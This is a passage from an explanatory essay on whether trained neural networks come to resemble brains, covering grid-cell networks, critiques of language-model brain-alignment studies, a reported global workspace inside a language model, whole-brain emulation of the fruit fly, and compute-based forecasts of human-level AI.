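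Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in a 2022 paper, *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained many networks with different settings and found that most learned to track their position but few developed grid-like units. Whether the units appeared depended on the experimenters' choices, especially about the form of the answers the network had to give.

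Some of the most successful networks had to output position as the activity of simulated place cells. The designers subtracted a wide bump from a narrow one, so that each cell fired most at one spot and dipped below its normal level in a ring around it. The subtraction removes patterns that change slowly across the room, and the smoothness of the bumps removes those that change quickly, so the remaining patterns mostly repeat at one distance. If the network's activity also can't be negative, a triangular grid is an efficient way to represent them. The designers had therefore unintentionally set the grid's spacing. A plain bump fits real place cells better, and with plain bumps this kind of network doesn't produce grids.

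The designers defended their work, and Schaeffer and his colleagues answered in two more papers. Dorrell and Whittington are more concerned about the unrealistic place cells than about the networks' need for carefully chosen settings. They don't consider that need a fatal flaw, since the brain might have those settings too.

The dispute also matters for other claims of convergence. If 100 network designs all learn a task and only five develop a brainlike feature, a paper about those five will make the task seem enough to produce the feature, although the other 95 show that it isn't. To make a convincing claim, researchers therefore have to report how often the feature appears across reasonable designs and whether they chose their design because it produced the feature. The edge detectors in image networks meet this standard much better, because they appear in many networks whose designers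 only wanted accurate labels.

### What else the networks need

Later work has made the claim about grid cells narrower but more credible. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) obtained triangular grids by requiring a step of a given length to change the network's internal activity by the same amount in every direction. Schaeffer himself later helped train networks that developed several modules, as animals have, without the odd place cells. The researchers instead imposed other requirements, including keeping different positions distinct and limiting the network's total activity.

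Path integration does seem to be important. Dorrell and Whittington review models that only have to represent position efficiently. These models produce two sets of grids, one rotated by 30 degrees relative to the other, unlike the grids in real modules. When the models also have to update their position after each movement, the grids line up. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells make sense for a system that must track its movements, tell many positions apart and keep its activity low and never negative. This reasonably explains why a brain would have grid cells, but it doesn't show that any machine that navigates will develop them.

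Even networks with realistic grids may not use them as a brain does. Besides ordinary grid cells, animals have grid cells that fire only when the animal is facing a certain way. In the leading theory of path integration, these cells pass activity to grid cells whose patterns lie slightly further in that direction, and estimates of the connections in real brains fit this arrangement. No trained network has reproduced it. In the standard recurrent networks that researchers have examined, units that fire in bands each track movement along one direction, and the network builds the grids from them. Those networks can still track their position without the grid units.

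## Language models and the brain's language areas

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate between languages, not to model the brain. Fukushima based the layers of his program on the visual cortex, but if a transformer resembles the brain's language areas, its designers didn't put the resemblance there. It may not be convergence either, because a language model learns from text that people wrote and could pick up some of the ways they organise words.

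The brain's language areas, which neuroscientists call the language network, are mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They respond much more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. According to *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), music and arithmetic barely activate them, and people with damage only to these areas have serious trouble with language but can largely still calculate and reason.

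### The first large comparisons

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and his colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The models ranged from transformers to simpler models that represent each word's meaning as a fixed list of numbers. The sets of recordings were small by machine learning standards, according to *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, a later reanalysis by Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues.

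| Recording method | People | Material | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 10 | Short passages, read one sentence at a time | 627 sentences |
| Electrodes on the surface of the brain | 5 | Eight-word sentences, read one word at a time | 416 words |
| fMRI | 5 | Eight spoken stories | 1,317 scans |

GPT2-XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted the recordings best and reached the noise ceiling on one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the brain better, and the team took this as evidence that the brain's language areas work by prediction too. Even untrained transformers, with random weights, did surprisingly well, which suggested that the design itself might be somewhat brainlike.

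GPT2-XL is tiny by current standards. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth tested larger models in their 2023 paper on scaling laws, using fMRI recordings of three people who had listened to many hours of podcast stories. Their text models ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the scores rose with the logarithm of size, by about 15% over the whole range. That range covers nearly eight doublings, so each doubling added about 2%. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would score only about 10% higher than the largest one tested.

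According to López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 fMRI studies, Antonello's team also found that widening a model's layers could worsen its predictions of brain activity if the model hadn't become better at language too.

### A comparison of more than 600 models

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) claim a broader convergence in *Alignment between Brains and AI*. They compared 36 language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 594 vision networks with fMRI recordings of four people looking at thousands of photographs. The vision networks processed the same photographs, while the language models read their captions.

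They used centred kernel alignment instead of fitting a regression. It measures whether things that are similar in one system are also similar in the other. Suppose photographs of a dog and a wolf produce similar activity in some brain region, and a photograph of a teapot produces very different activity. The score will be high if the captions for the dog and the wolf also produce similar activity in a language model and the caption for the teapot doesn't. The calculation compares two large tables of these similarities, one for the brain and one for the network, and a score of 1 means they match perfectly.

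Brain alignment had a correlation of 0.89 with the language models' performance on a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests, and 0.53 with the vision networks' accuracy on ImageNet, although Linsley and colleagues had found that alignment declined among the most accurate vision networks. Performance therefore accounts for about 79% of the variation in alignment among the language models but only 28% among the vision networks.

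Shen and colleagues also followed some networks through training. In the Pythia language models, alignment started to rise after 1% of training and levelled off after about 10%, when scores on two language tests had reached only half their maximum. In the vision networks, alignment reached about 85% of its maximum after 20% of training, and accuracy improved more slowly. Shen and colleagues suggest that brainlike representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability.

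The 0.89 correlation is weak evidence about the language network, because the people in the scanner were looking at pictures. The language models matched limbic regions and the default mode network particularly well, and these regions are associated more with emotion, memory and inward thought than with grammar. The 36 models also come from a few families, and the more capable ones are usually larger, so the correlation can't separate the effects of ability and size.

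Language models' scores for one person's brain correlated at 0.997 or higher with their scores for another's. Shen and colleagues see this as a sign of universal principles. But brains differ quite a lot, so the scores could also depend mostly on some general property of the model and very little on the brain.

The order of events during training doesn't show that alignment is necessary for a model's abilities either. Children grow taller before they learn algebra, but they don't need the extra height to learn it. A better test would be to change the alignment deliberately and measure the effect on the model's abilities.

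*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. These models did worse on language tests, especially those involving meaning and grammar. This is better evidence for Shen's suggestion than the timing is. However, the easiest way to make a model bad at predicting brain activity may be to scramble its information about meaning and grammar. That would lower its test scores even if the brain's particular way of representing language didn't matter.

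### High scores from simple features

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. That team had split the sentences at random between the fitting and test sets, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both.

Suppose a voxel's activity is 5.1, 4.9, 5.2 and 4.8 during the four sentences of a passage about volcanoes, and around 2 during a passage about opera. If only the third volcano sentence is in the test set, a predictor can average the other three and get 4.9, which is close to the true value of 5.2. This requires only a label showing which passage each sentence came from, and no information about volcanoes or even about language. If the whole volcano passage is in the test set, the predictor has no other sentences from that passage to average.

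Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor of this kind that used only information about which sentences came close together. With the random split, it beat GPT2-XL on the short passages. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one of the two experiments and 63% in the other. Keeping whole passages together moved GPT2-XL's middle layers from the worst predictors of brain activity to the best.

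The researchers also found out why untrained transformers did so well. GPT2-XL produces a set of numbers for each word, and they added these up over each sentence. In the untrained network, the numbers were slightly positive on average, so the total grew with the length of the sentence. The network also marks the position of each word. Sentence length and word position together accounted for 98% of what the untrained network explained in one experiment and 100% in the other. Its score was therefore no reason to think that transformers are brainlike by design.

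For the trained network, the researchers kept whole passages together and added features one at a time. The table gives the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the features accounted for at each stage.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Also a fixed meaning for each word | 81% | 90% |
| Also the sense of each word in context (such as "mouse" the animal or the device) | 86% | 93% |
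| Also sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

GPT2-XL explained only 3–4% of the variation in these recordings, though much of the rest is noise. Its information about whole sentences, beyond the individual words, accounts for only a small part of that 3–4%.

Hadidi and colleagues extended the reanalysis to 45 models. When they kept passages and stories whole, models that were better at predicting the next word no longer reliably predicted brain responses better, although models that use context still beat fixed lists of word meanings. Transformers that read only from left to right, like GPT-2, had no consistent advantage over those that read in both directions. Earlier studies had found such an advantage partly because they used the network's activity at the last word of a sentence. With this method, left-to-right transformers did significantly better in about half of the comparisons on the short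 passages, but in less than a tenth when activity was averaged over all the words.

The critics have become more careful about how far their results extend. Their 2025 preprint was titled *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, but in the version published in 2026 they say their results don't imply that the whole field has failed. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had split the data at random, and studies with longer, more natural stories often find that models that predict text better also predict brain activity better.

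Position can also be a relevant clue. In the electrode recordings, activity in many places rises over the course of a sentence, probably because the reader is building up its meaning. A feature that only counts words could therefore reflect a real part of language processing.

### Larger models have more numbers to fit

A larger model gives the regression more numbers for each word. In the OPT family, which Antonello's team used, a layer of the 125-million-parameter model has 768, and a layer of the 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168. Extra numbers can help even if they are random mixtures of the input, because each mixture may carry some information about the sentence that the others don't.

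One way to control for this is to compare each trained model with an untrained one with the same architecture and size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model scores 0.10 before training and 0.20 after, while a large one scores 0.15 before and 0.23 after. The large model scores higher after training, but training added only 0.08 to its score, compared with 0.10 for the small model. López-Cardona and colleagues report that a study by Lin and colleagues found roughly this pattern. When the study controlled for the number of dimensions, larger models no longer aligned better with the brain, and training may even have contributed less to their alignment.

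AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that model size doesn't reliably predict brain alignment once the number of features is the same. This is compatible with Parra's finding that the correlations survive compression to fewer dimensions, because alignment can be real without increasing with model size.

The objection doesn't fully explain the results with podcast stories, because widening the layers sometimes made those predictions worse. Lin's team also used smaller sets of recordings, which wide models are more likely to overfit. Larger models may therefore have a real advantage that appears only with many hours of data from each person. Even then, a 2% gain for each doubling in size is slow progress toward a brainlike system.

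### What models learn after alignment levels off

AlKhamissi and colleagues measured brain alignment at 34 points in the training of eight Pythia models of different sizes, using five sets of brain recordings. For about the first 128 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of training, alignment stayed at the level of an untrained network. It then rose sharply until about 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly level until training ended at 300 billion. The curve was much the same for models of very different sizes.

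*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes between formal and functional competence. Formal competence means knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" rather than "is". Functional competence means using language to deal with the world, such as to work out where the keys are. The models' brain alignment followed their formal competence fairly closely. It was more weakly related to their functional competence, which kept growing after alignment had stopped increasing.

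This makes sense if the language network mostly handles language and other parts of the brain handle reasoning. A person's language network doesn't do arithmetic, so we wouldn't expect a model that gets better at mathematics to match it more closely. But this also means we can learn little about how a more capable model thinks from its alignment with these areas.

The models also stopped behaving like human readers. People slow down at words they don't expect, and early in training, the words a model rates as unlikely tend to be the ones that slow people down. Later the model predicts text better than people do. For example, it may assign a high probability to an obscure botanist's surname that would make almost any reader pause. The link between brain alignment and next-word prediction disappeared after about 2 billion tokens of training, and in the larger models, brain alignment and humanlike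 reading behaviour eventually moved in opposite directions.

Schrimpf is one of this paper's two senior authors, so his own group has given up the simple version of its 2021 claim, in which models that predict better also match the brain better.

The paper by AlKhamissi and colleagues also bears on the comparison of more than 600 models. When they gave networks random text instead of what the volunteers had read or heard, centred kernel alignment detected the difference less well than regression did, and they concluded that it overestimates alignment. They also suggest why alignment might seem to come before ability. Most tests count only right and wrong answers. If a model's probability for the right one of two answers rises from 30% to 48%, it has learned a good deal, but it still picks the wrong answer, so its score doesn't change. A continuous measure such as alignment would detect the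 improvement earlier.

### Which claims survive

The basic finding holds up reasonably well. The activity of a trained language model predicts some activity in the brain's language network, even for passages not used in the fitting. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* found this in all three languages it tested. The main reason for doubt is that no model passed Jia's stricter tests.

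Models and brains seem to share mostly information about the meanings of words, with a smaller contribution from context. López-Cardona and colleagues cite a study by Merlin and Toneva in which some alignment remained after controlling for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word. So models and brains probably overlap somewhat in how they represent sentences, but nobody has shown that the overlap is large.

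The original recordings don't support the claim that untrained transformers are brainlike. This kind of research also gives much less support than it once did to the claim that the brain works by predicting the next word, although people read unexpected words more slowly, which still suggests that the brain makes predictions of some sort. In the three-language study, a word's unpredictability didn't explain which layers of a model matched the brain best. Researchers haven't settled whether larger models match the brain better.

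Models and brains also differ in fairly systematic ways. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* used a language model to suggest what the parts of some stories with badly predicted brain responses had in common. The two main themes were social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Extra training on those subjects improved GPT2-XL's match to the brain, so at least some of the difference came from what the model had learned. GPT2-XL is an old model, and current models have learned far more about both subjects, so this gap may have narrowed.

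Of the four levels of resemblance, the best evidence is for partly shared representations, with much less for a shared method. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that researchers can't yet tell a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation, partly because they know less about how the brain processes language than about how it processes vision.

### The words a child hears

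Children learn language from far fewer words than current models are trained on. Researchers often take 100 million words as a realistic amount for a child, roughly what one hears in the first ten years. Alibaba said it trained Qwen3, a family of models from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common estimate for English, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many.

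Language models don't need most of this text to learn grammar, so the ratio exaggerates how much less efficiently they learn than children do. They also pick up chemistry, case law and dozens of languages, which a ten-year-old doesn't. Pythia's brain alignment levelled off at 8 billion tokens, which may be a fairer figure to compare. That is about 6 billion words, still 60 times what a child hears in ten years.

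A study by Hosseini and colleagues suggested that the difference might be much smaller. They found that brain alignment was already close to its maximum in models trained on 100 million words. However, Hadidi and colleagues list this among the studies that split the passages at random, and on that test a predictor that has never processed any text does about as well as GPT2-XL. Pythia's alignment was also only just starting to rise at 128 million tokens, which is almost exactly 100 million words. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Pythia had been trained on most of its text once by then, while a model with a small collection of text is usually trained on it many times. Still, it isn't clear that training a language model on as many words as a child encounters is enough to make it resemble the language network.

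Children also encounter words differently from language models. A toddler hears "hot" as her father pulls her hand away from the stove, and she can ask for things and see whether she gets them, while a model being trained to predict text gets only the text. This counts against the idea that they learn in the same way, even if they end up with similar representations of what words mean. Evolution has also shaped the child's brain before she starts learning, whereas a language model starts with random weights.

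### A workspace inside a language model

The language network doesn't seem to do most of a person's deliberate reasoning, so comparing a model's reasoning with the brain's requires a different theory. One candidate is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed into a theory about neurons. It holds that many specialised processes do most of the brain's work, running at the same time and outside awareness. Only a little information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all the other processes. For example, a driver can keep her car in its lane without thinking about it. When a ball rolls into the road, she can brake, shout a warning, work out that a child may follow and remember the episode that evening. According to the theory,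 being conscious of the ball means having information about it available for all these uses.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported something similar inside a language model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found it with a tool they developed called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. Gradient descent uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights, but the lens applies it to the network's activity. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how that activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts.

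Suppose nudging a layer's activity by 0.1 in a certain direction raises the model's later score for the word "spider" by 0.3 in one text, 0.1 in another and 0.2 in a third. The average increase is 0.2, or 2 per unit of movement. If the scores for other words change much less on average, activity in that direction indicates that the model is ready to output "spider", even if it never does. Averaging matters because a nudge might change the score for "spider" in a single text for some incidental reason.

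The lens picks out a set of representations that the researchers call the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe it as lying within a band of the model's middle layers. The comparison with the brain depends on how the model uses these representations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe, control and reason with their consciously accessible thoughts, but not the automatic processing that keeps their bodies upright. MindBlog reports that the J-space has all five properties that the researchers associate with a workspace.

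Some of these properties are better evidence than others. The lens selects representations by their effect on the model's words, so it isn't surprising that the model can report what they contain. If the model also uses them for reasoning that it doesn't write down, that is stronger evidence, because the method doesn't guarantee it. The contrast with automatic processing also matters, because calling part of the network a workspace would add nothing if everything in it were equally available for every purpose.

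The claim is about function, not experience or physical structure. It could be true of a system that feels nothing, unless the theory is right that making information widely available is the same as having an experience. In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, neurons with long-range connections keep information active in the workspace by sending signals back and forth. For each token, a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction only. It can return to an earlier result through attention or by reading its own output, but this is a different mechanism.

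Dehaene and Naccache wrote their reply at Anthropic's invitation, according to the company's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They ask in the reply's title whether such a workspace would be conscious. They exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, while the paper was still being revised, partly in response to their questions. That scrutiny probably improved the work, but it isn't a replication. Anthropic studied its own model, and researchers elsewhere would need to find the same structure in other developers' models.

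If they do, the resemblance will be more interesting than a high brain score, because it concerns how a system uses information as well as what information it has. It would still be hard to tell convergence from imitation. People constantly write about what they are thinking, have just noticed or are trying to remember, and a model that learns to continue such text may need something like a workspace to do it well. A model trained only on material with no descriptions of thought, such as chess games or protein sequences, would be a clearer test.

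## Brain emulation, and forecasts from the brain's computing power

If a language model resembles a brain, the resemblance comes mostly from training. A more direct way to get a brainlike machine would be whole-brain emulation, in which a computer simulates one particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Nobody has managed this for any animal. Other researchers only estimate how much computing the brain does and ask when machines will do as much.

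### How an emulation would work

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, grouped the work under scanning, translation and simulation. Translation covers two quite different jobs, so the plan is easier to follow as four steps:

1. Scan the brain. Technicians chemically preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
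2. Trace the neurons. Software follows each one from slice to slice and finds the synapses. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.
3. Model the cells. Researchers work out how each neuron and synapse responds to signals, judging from its shape and type.
4. Run the model. A computer updates every cell from moment to moment, and a simulated body or a robot supplies the senses and carries out the movements.

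This plan is attractive because nobody has to understand how the brain thinks. A programmer can play an old console game on a laptop by writing software that imitates the console's chips, without knowing how the game works. The software doesn't have to imitate the electric currents in the chips either, because the ones and zeros don't depend on the exact voltages.

Sandberg and Bostrom call this independence "scale separation", and their plan assumes that brains have it too. If molecular events inside a synapse regularly change what the whole brain does, an emulation has to include the molecules, which may make it impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from whole brain modules down to quantum physics. Most of the experts at their 2007 workshop guessed that a level somewhere between a network of firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each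 cell would be enough.

An emulation has to produce its behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would either have the memory or lack it. It would match the person in task, method, internal representation and even wiring, and differ only in material.

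### Hanson's argument that copies might come first

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulations, or "ems", might arrive before anyone designs an equally capable AI. He had asked AI researchers how far their specialities had come in twenty years, and they typically answered 5–10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. Emulation needs only better scanners, better cell models and faster computers, and Hanson thought all three might be ready within about a century.

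Hanson's argument was reasonable for AI that people write by hand, since they have to understand a skill before they can program it. It is much weaker for trained networks. Nobody understands in detail how a large language model works, yet engineers can train one. Hanson saw the same main advantage in copying a brain, but training doesn't require a scanner. Work on emulation might also give engineers enough ideas to build a brain-inspired design without copying a brain.

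### The fruit fly

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, no one has faithfully emulated the worm.

In October 2024, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues published the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, tracing 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Software did most of the tracing, but people spent about 33 years of labour correcting it, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 620,000 times as many as the fly's.

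In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a simulation. Incoming spikes raise or lower each model neuron's voltage, which otherwise leaks back to its resting level. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 7 units, that each synapse adds 0.3 per spike, and that a neighbour connects to it through ten synapses. One spike from the neighbour adds 3. Three spikes in quick succession add nearly 9, so the neuron fires. If the spikes come far apart, the voltage leaks away between them and the neuron doesn't fire. The number of synapses came from the connectome, and software predicted which ones excite and which inhibit. The researchers took everything else from earlier work except how much one synapse changes the voltage per spike, which they adjusted themselves.

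Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, as it does in a real fly. This happened in every simulation with the true wiring but in only 1 of 100 with the connection strengths shuffled, so the result depends on the wiring map.

Shiu and colleagues next activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and in real flies whose neurons they had made sensitive to light. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 of them did. It missed another 4. They describe this as over 90% accuracy, which is correct but a little flattering, because only 14 of the 106 types made real flies extend the tube, and a model that never predicted extension would be 87% accurate. Finding 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm is more impressive.

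One of the neuron types the model missed, called Phantom, seems to cause feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so there was no activity for Phantom to suppress.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that Shiu has joined, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, cleans its antennae and eats. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, neuroscientists asked for evidence that this was an uploaded fly and wondered how the model controlled a body when it seemed to have no spinal cord. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a few of the model's output neurons control its direction and speed, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The company used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a fly's brain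 to its body, and chose by hand how strongly they affect its movements. It calls the fly's vision "decorative" because it barely influences what the fly does.

A map of a male fly's nervous system now includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The map has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. After its release, people posted videos in which "fly brains" played video games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and hardly used what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, but such a program can learn a game without the connectome.

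### What a connectome leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong they are or how long a signal takes to cross them. It also leaves out the electrical properties of each cell. Electron microscopes show shapes much better than molecules, so different receptors look the same in the images. Neuromodulators are largely missing too, so the map of a hungry fly looks much like the map of a full one, although the two flies respond differently to sugar.

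Recordings from living brains could fill some of these gaps, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues say that wiring and activity data from the same individual are exceptionally rare.

The most serious omission is probably learning. A connectome records the brain's connections at one moment, but not the rules by which they change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a forum memo whose author worked out many of the estimates with an AI model, suggests that an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories. This matters more for people than for flies. Fly brains are wired much alike, and the wiring itself determines much of what they do. For example,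 one ring of neurons serves as a compass. In the mammalian cortex, much more depends on what the animal has learned.

### The mouse, the human and the latest assessments

In 2025 a large American project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The map contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as the whole fly brain, and 523 million synapses, although people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and reviewers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

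The Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the human brain, began in 2013 under Henry Markram, who had said in 2009 that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists objected to its plans in an open letter in 2014, and the project later turned to other goals. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced brain atlases and useful software but no simulated human brain.

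Computers can already simulate nearly as many neurons as a human brain has, but the simulated cells are very simple, and their wiring can't be copied from a human connectome because none exists. The main shortage is data. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping a neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a similar 2023 estimate for the mouse, with $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Better software could remove most of the correction cost. Zanichelli and colleagues think it has already reduced that cost to about the same as imaging, at least for samples of a cubic millimetre.

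The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human emulation will happen, but is probably a few decades off. One of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 assessment, so the two opinions aren't independent. The forum memo's author expects AI that generally matches people within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, and thinks emulation is unlikely to come first. Even with such an AI's help, preparing tissue and testing the method on mice would probably take about a year.

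Hanson's order therefore looks wrong at present. Language models do paid work, while the best fly simulation can't learn. A large enough investment could speed up brain emulation, but fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

### Moravec's timetable

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that computing power would determine when robots became intelligent. In Scientific American in 2008, he estimated the brain's power by starting with the retina, whose circuits detect edges and movement in about a million small patches of the scene, ten times a second. He knew from his work on robot vision that each detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions, so the retina does the equivalent of 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs 75,000 times as much as these circuits, so he multiplied by 75,000 to get 75 trillion,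 which he rounded up to 100 trillion instructions a second.

He expected robots with the abilities of a lizard by 2010 and of a human by 2040. The lizardlike robot would be as big as a person and do simple chores such as dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage.

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power at only 10 trillion operations a second, yet he had already dated human-level robots to 2030–2040. A large error in the estimate moves the date only a little, because when computing power doubles every year, as Moravec said it had in the 1990s, a tenfold increase takes just over three years.

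Computing hardware improved roughly on the schedule Moravec predicted, but the robots he expected have not followed. His lizard-level robot needed 20 billion instructions a second. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does about 67 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, which is over 3,000 times as many and not far short of his figure for a human. (Instructions and arithmetic operations aren't quite the same, but the difference doesn't matter at this scale.) No robot yet does the chores on his list reliably in an ordinary house.

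Moravec wrote that if robots still lacked some skills once computers matched the whole brain, this would count against his view, and scientists would have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack. Handling objects is now such a skill, but the reason could be more ordinary, since robots also lack good touch sensors and recordings to learn from. He was right in 1993 that reasoning would be easier for machines than perceiving and acting.

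### Carlsmith's estimate and Cotra's forecast

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed estimates of the brain's computing power in a 2020 report. One method counts the spikes that pass through synapses. The brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 a second in total. If imitating the effect of each one takes 1 to 100 operations, the brain's total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith compared this with other methods, including one based on the retina like Moravec's. He concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second is enough to match what the brain does, given the right software, and unlikely that more than 10^21 is needed.

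An emulation could need far more computing power than Carlsmith estimated. According to the forum memo, one fairly detailed cell model in the 2025 assessment takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, or 14,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to do the brain's tasks by any method, whereas an emulation has to do them the way the brain does, including any steps that exist only because cells are made of proteins and salt water.

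In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's estimate as part of a forecast of when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She assumed that such a system would need about ten times as much computing to run as a brain, because engineers' designs would be less efficient. Training it would take much more, and she guessed how much from several biological comparisons. The lowest was the computing that a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 operations. The highest was all the computing by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which combined the size of the brain with the way neural networks' need for data grows with their size. Then she projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast algorithms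 would improve and how much companies would spend. She put the chance that somebody could afford the training by about 2050 at 50%. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

### A lifetime of thinking

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second, a brain would perform about 10^24 operations in that time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025. On these figures, training GPT-4 used as much computing as 20 people do in thirty years, and training Grok 4 used as much as 500 people do.

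The comparison depends heavily on the estimate for the brain.

| Brain's operations per second | In thirty years | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low end of the signal count) | 10^22 | 2,000 lifetimes | 50,000 lifetimes |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 10^24 | 20 lifetimes | 500 lifetimes |
| 10^17 (high end of the signal count) | 10^26 | a fifth of a lifetime | 5 lifetimes |
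| 1.4 × 10^19 (detailed emulation) | 1.4 × 10^28 | about 1/700 of a lifetime | about 1/28 of a lifetime |

If the central figure is roughly right, a lifetime's worth of computing is not enough to produce a humanlike mind with the methods companies used for these models. GPT-4 was trained with twenty times that amount and still couldn't do many things an ordinary thirty-year-old can, such as learn a new job over several months. Cotra was therefore sensible to give the lifetime figure little weight.

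The calculation doesn't show that people learn 500 times as efficiently as Grok 4, because the two learn different things and evolution had already shaped the person's brain. The same problems affect the comparison with the words a child hears. The calculation also doesn't show that a network with more computing than a brain works like one, because it compares only the amount of computing, not the method.

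### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, attacked forecasts of this kind in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a brain and an AI use computing in different ways, so the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude from that that human-level AI had to arrive when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, how much computing an AI needs depends on how much its makers know. A good idea can cut the amount enormously, and nobody can use biology to predict when someone will have that idea.

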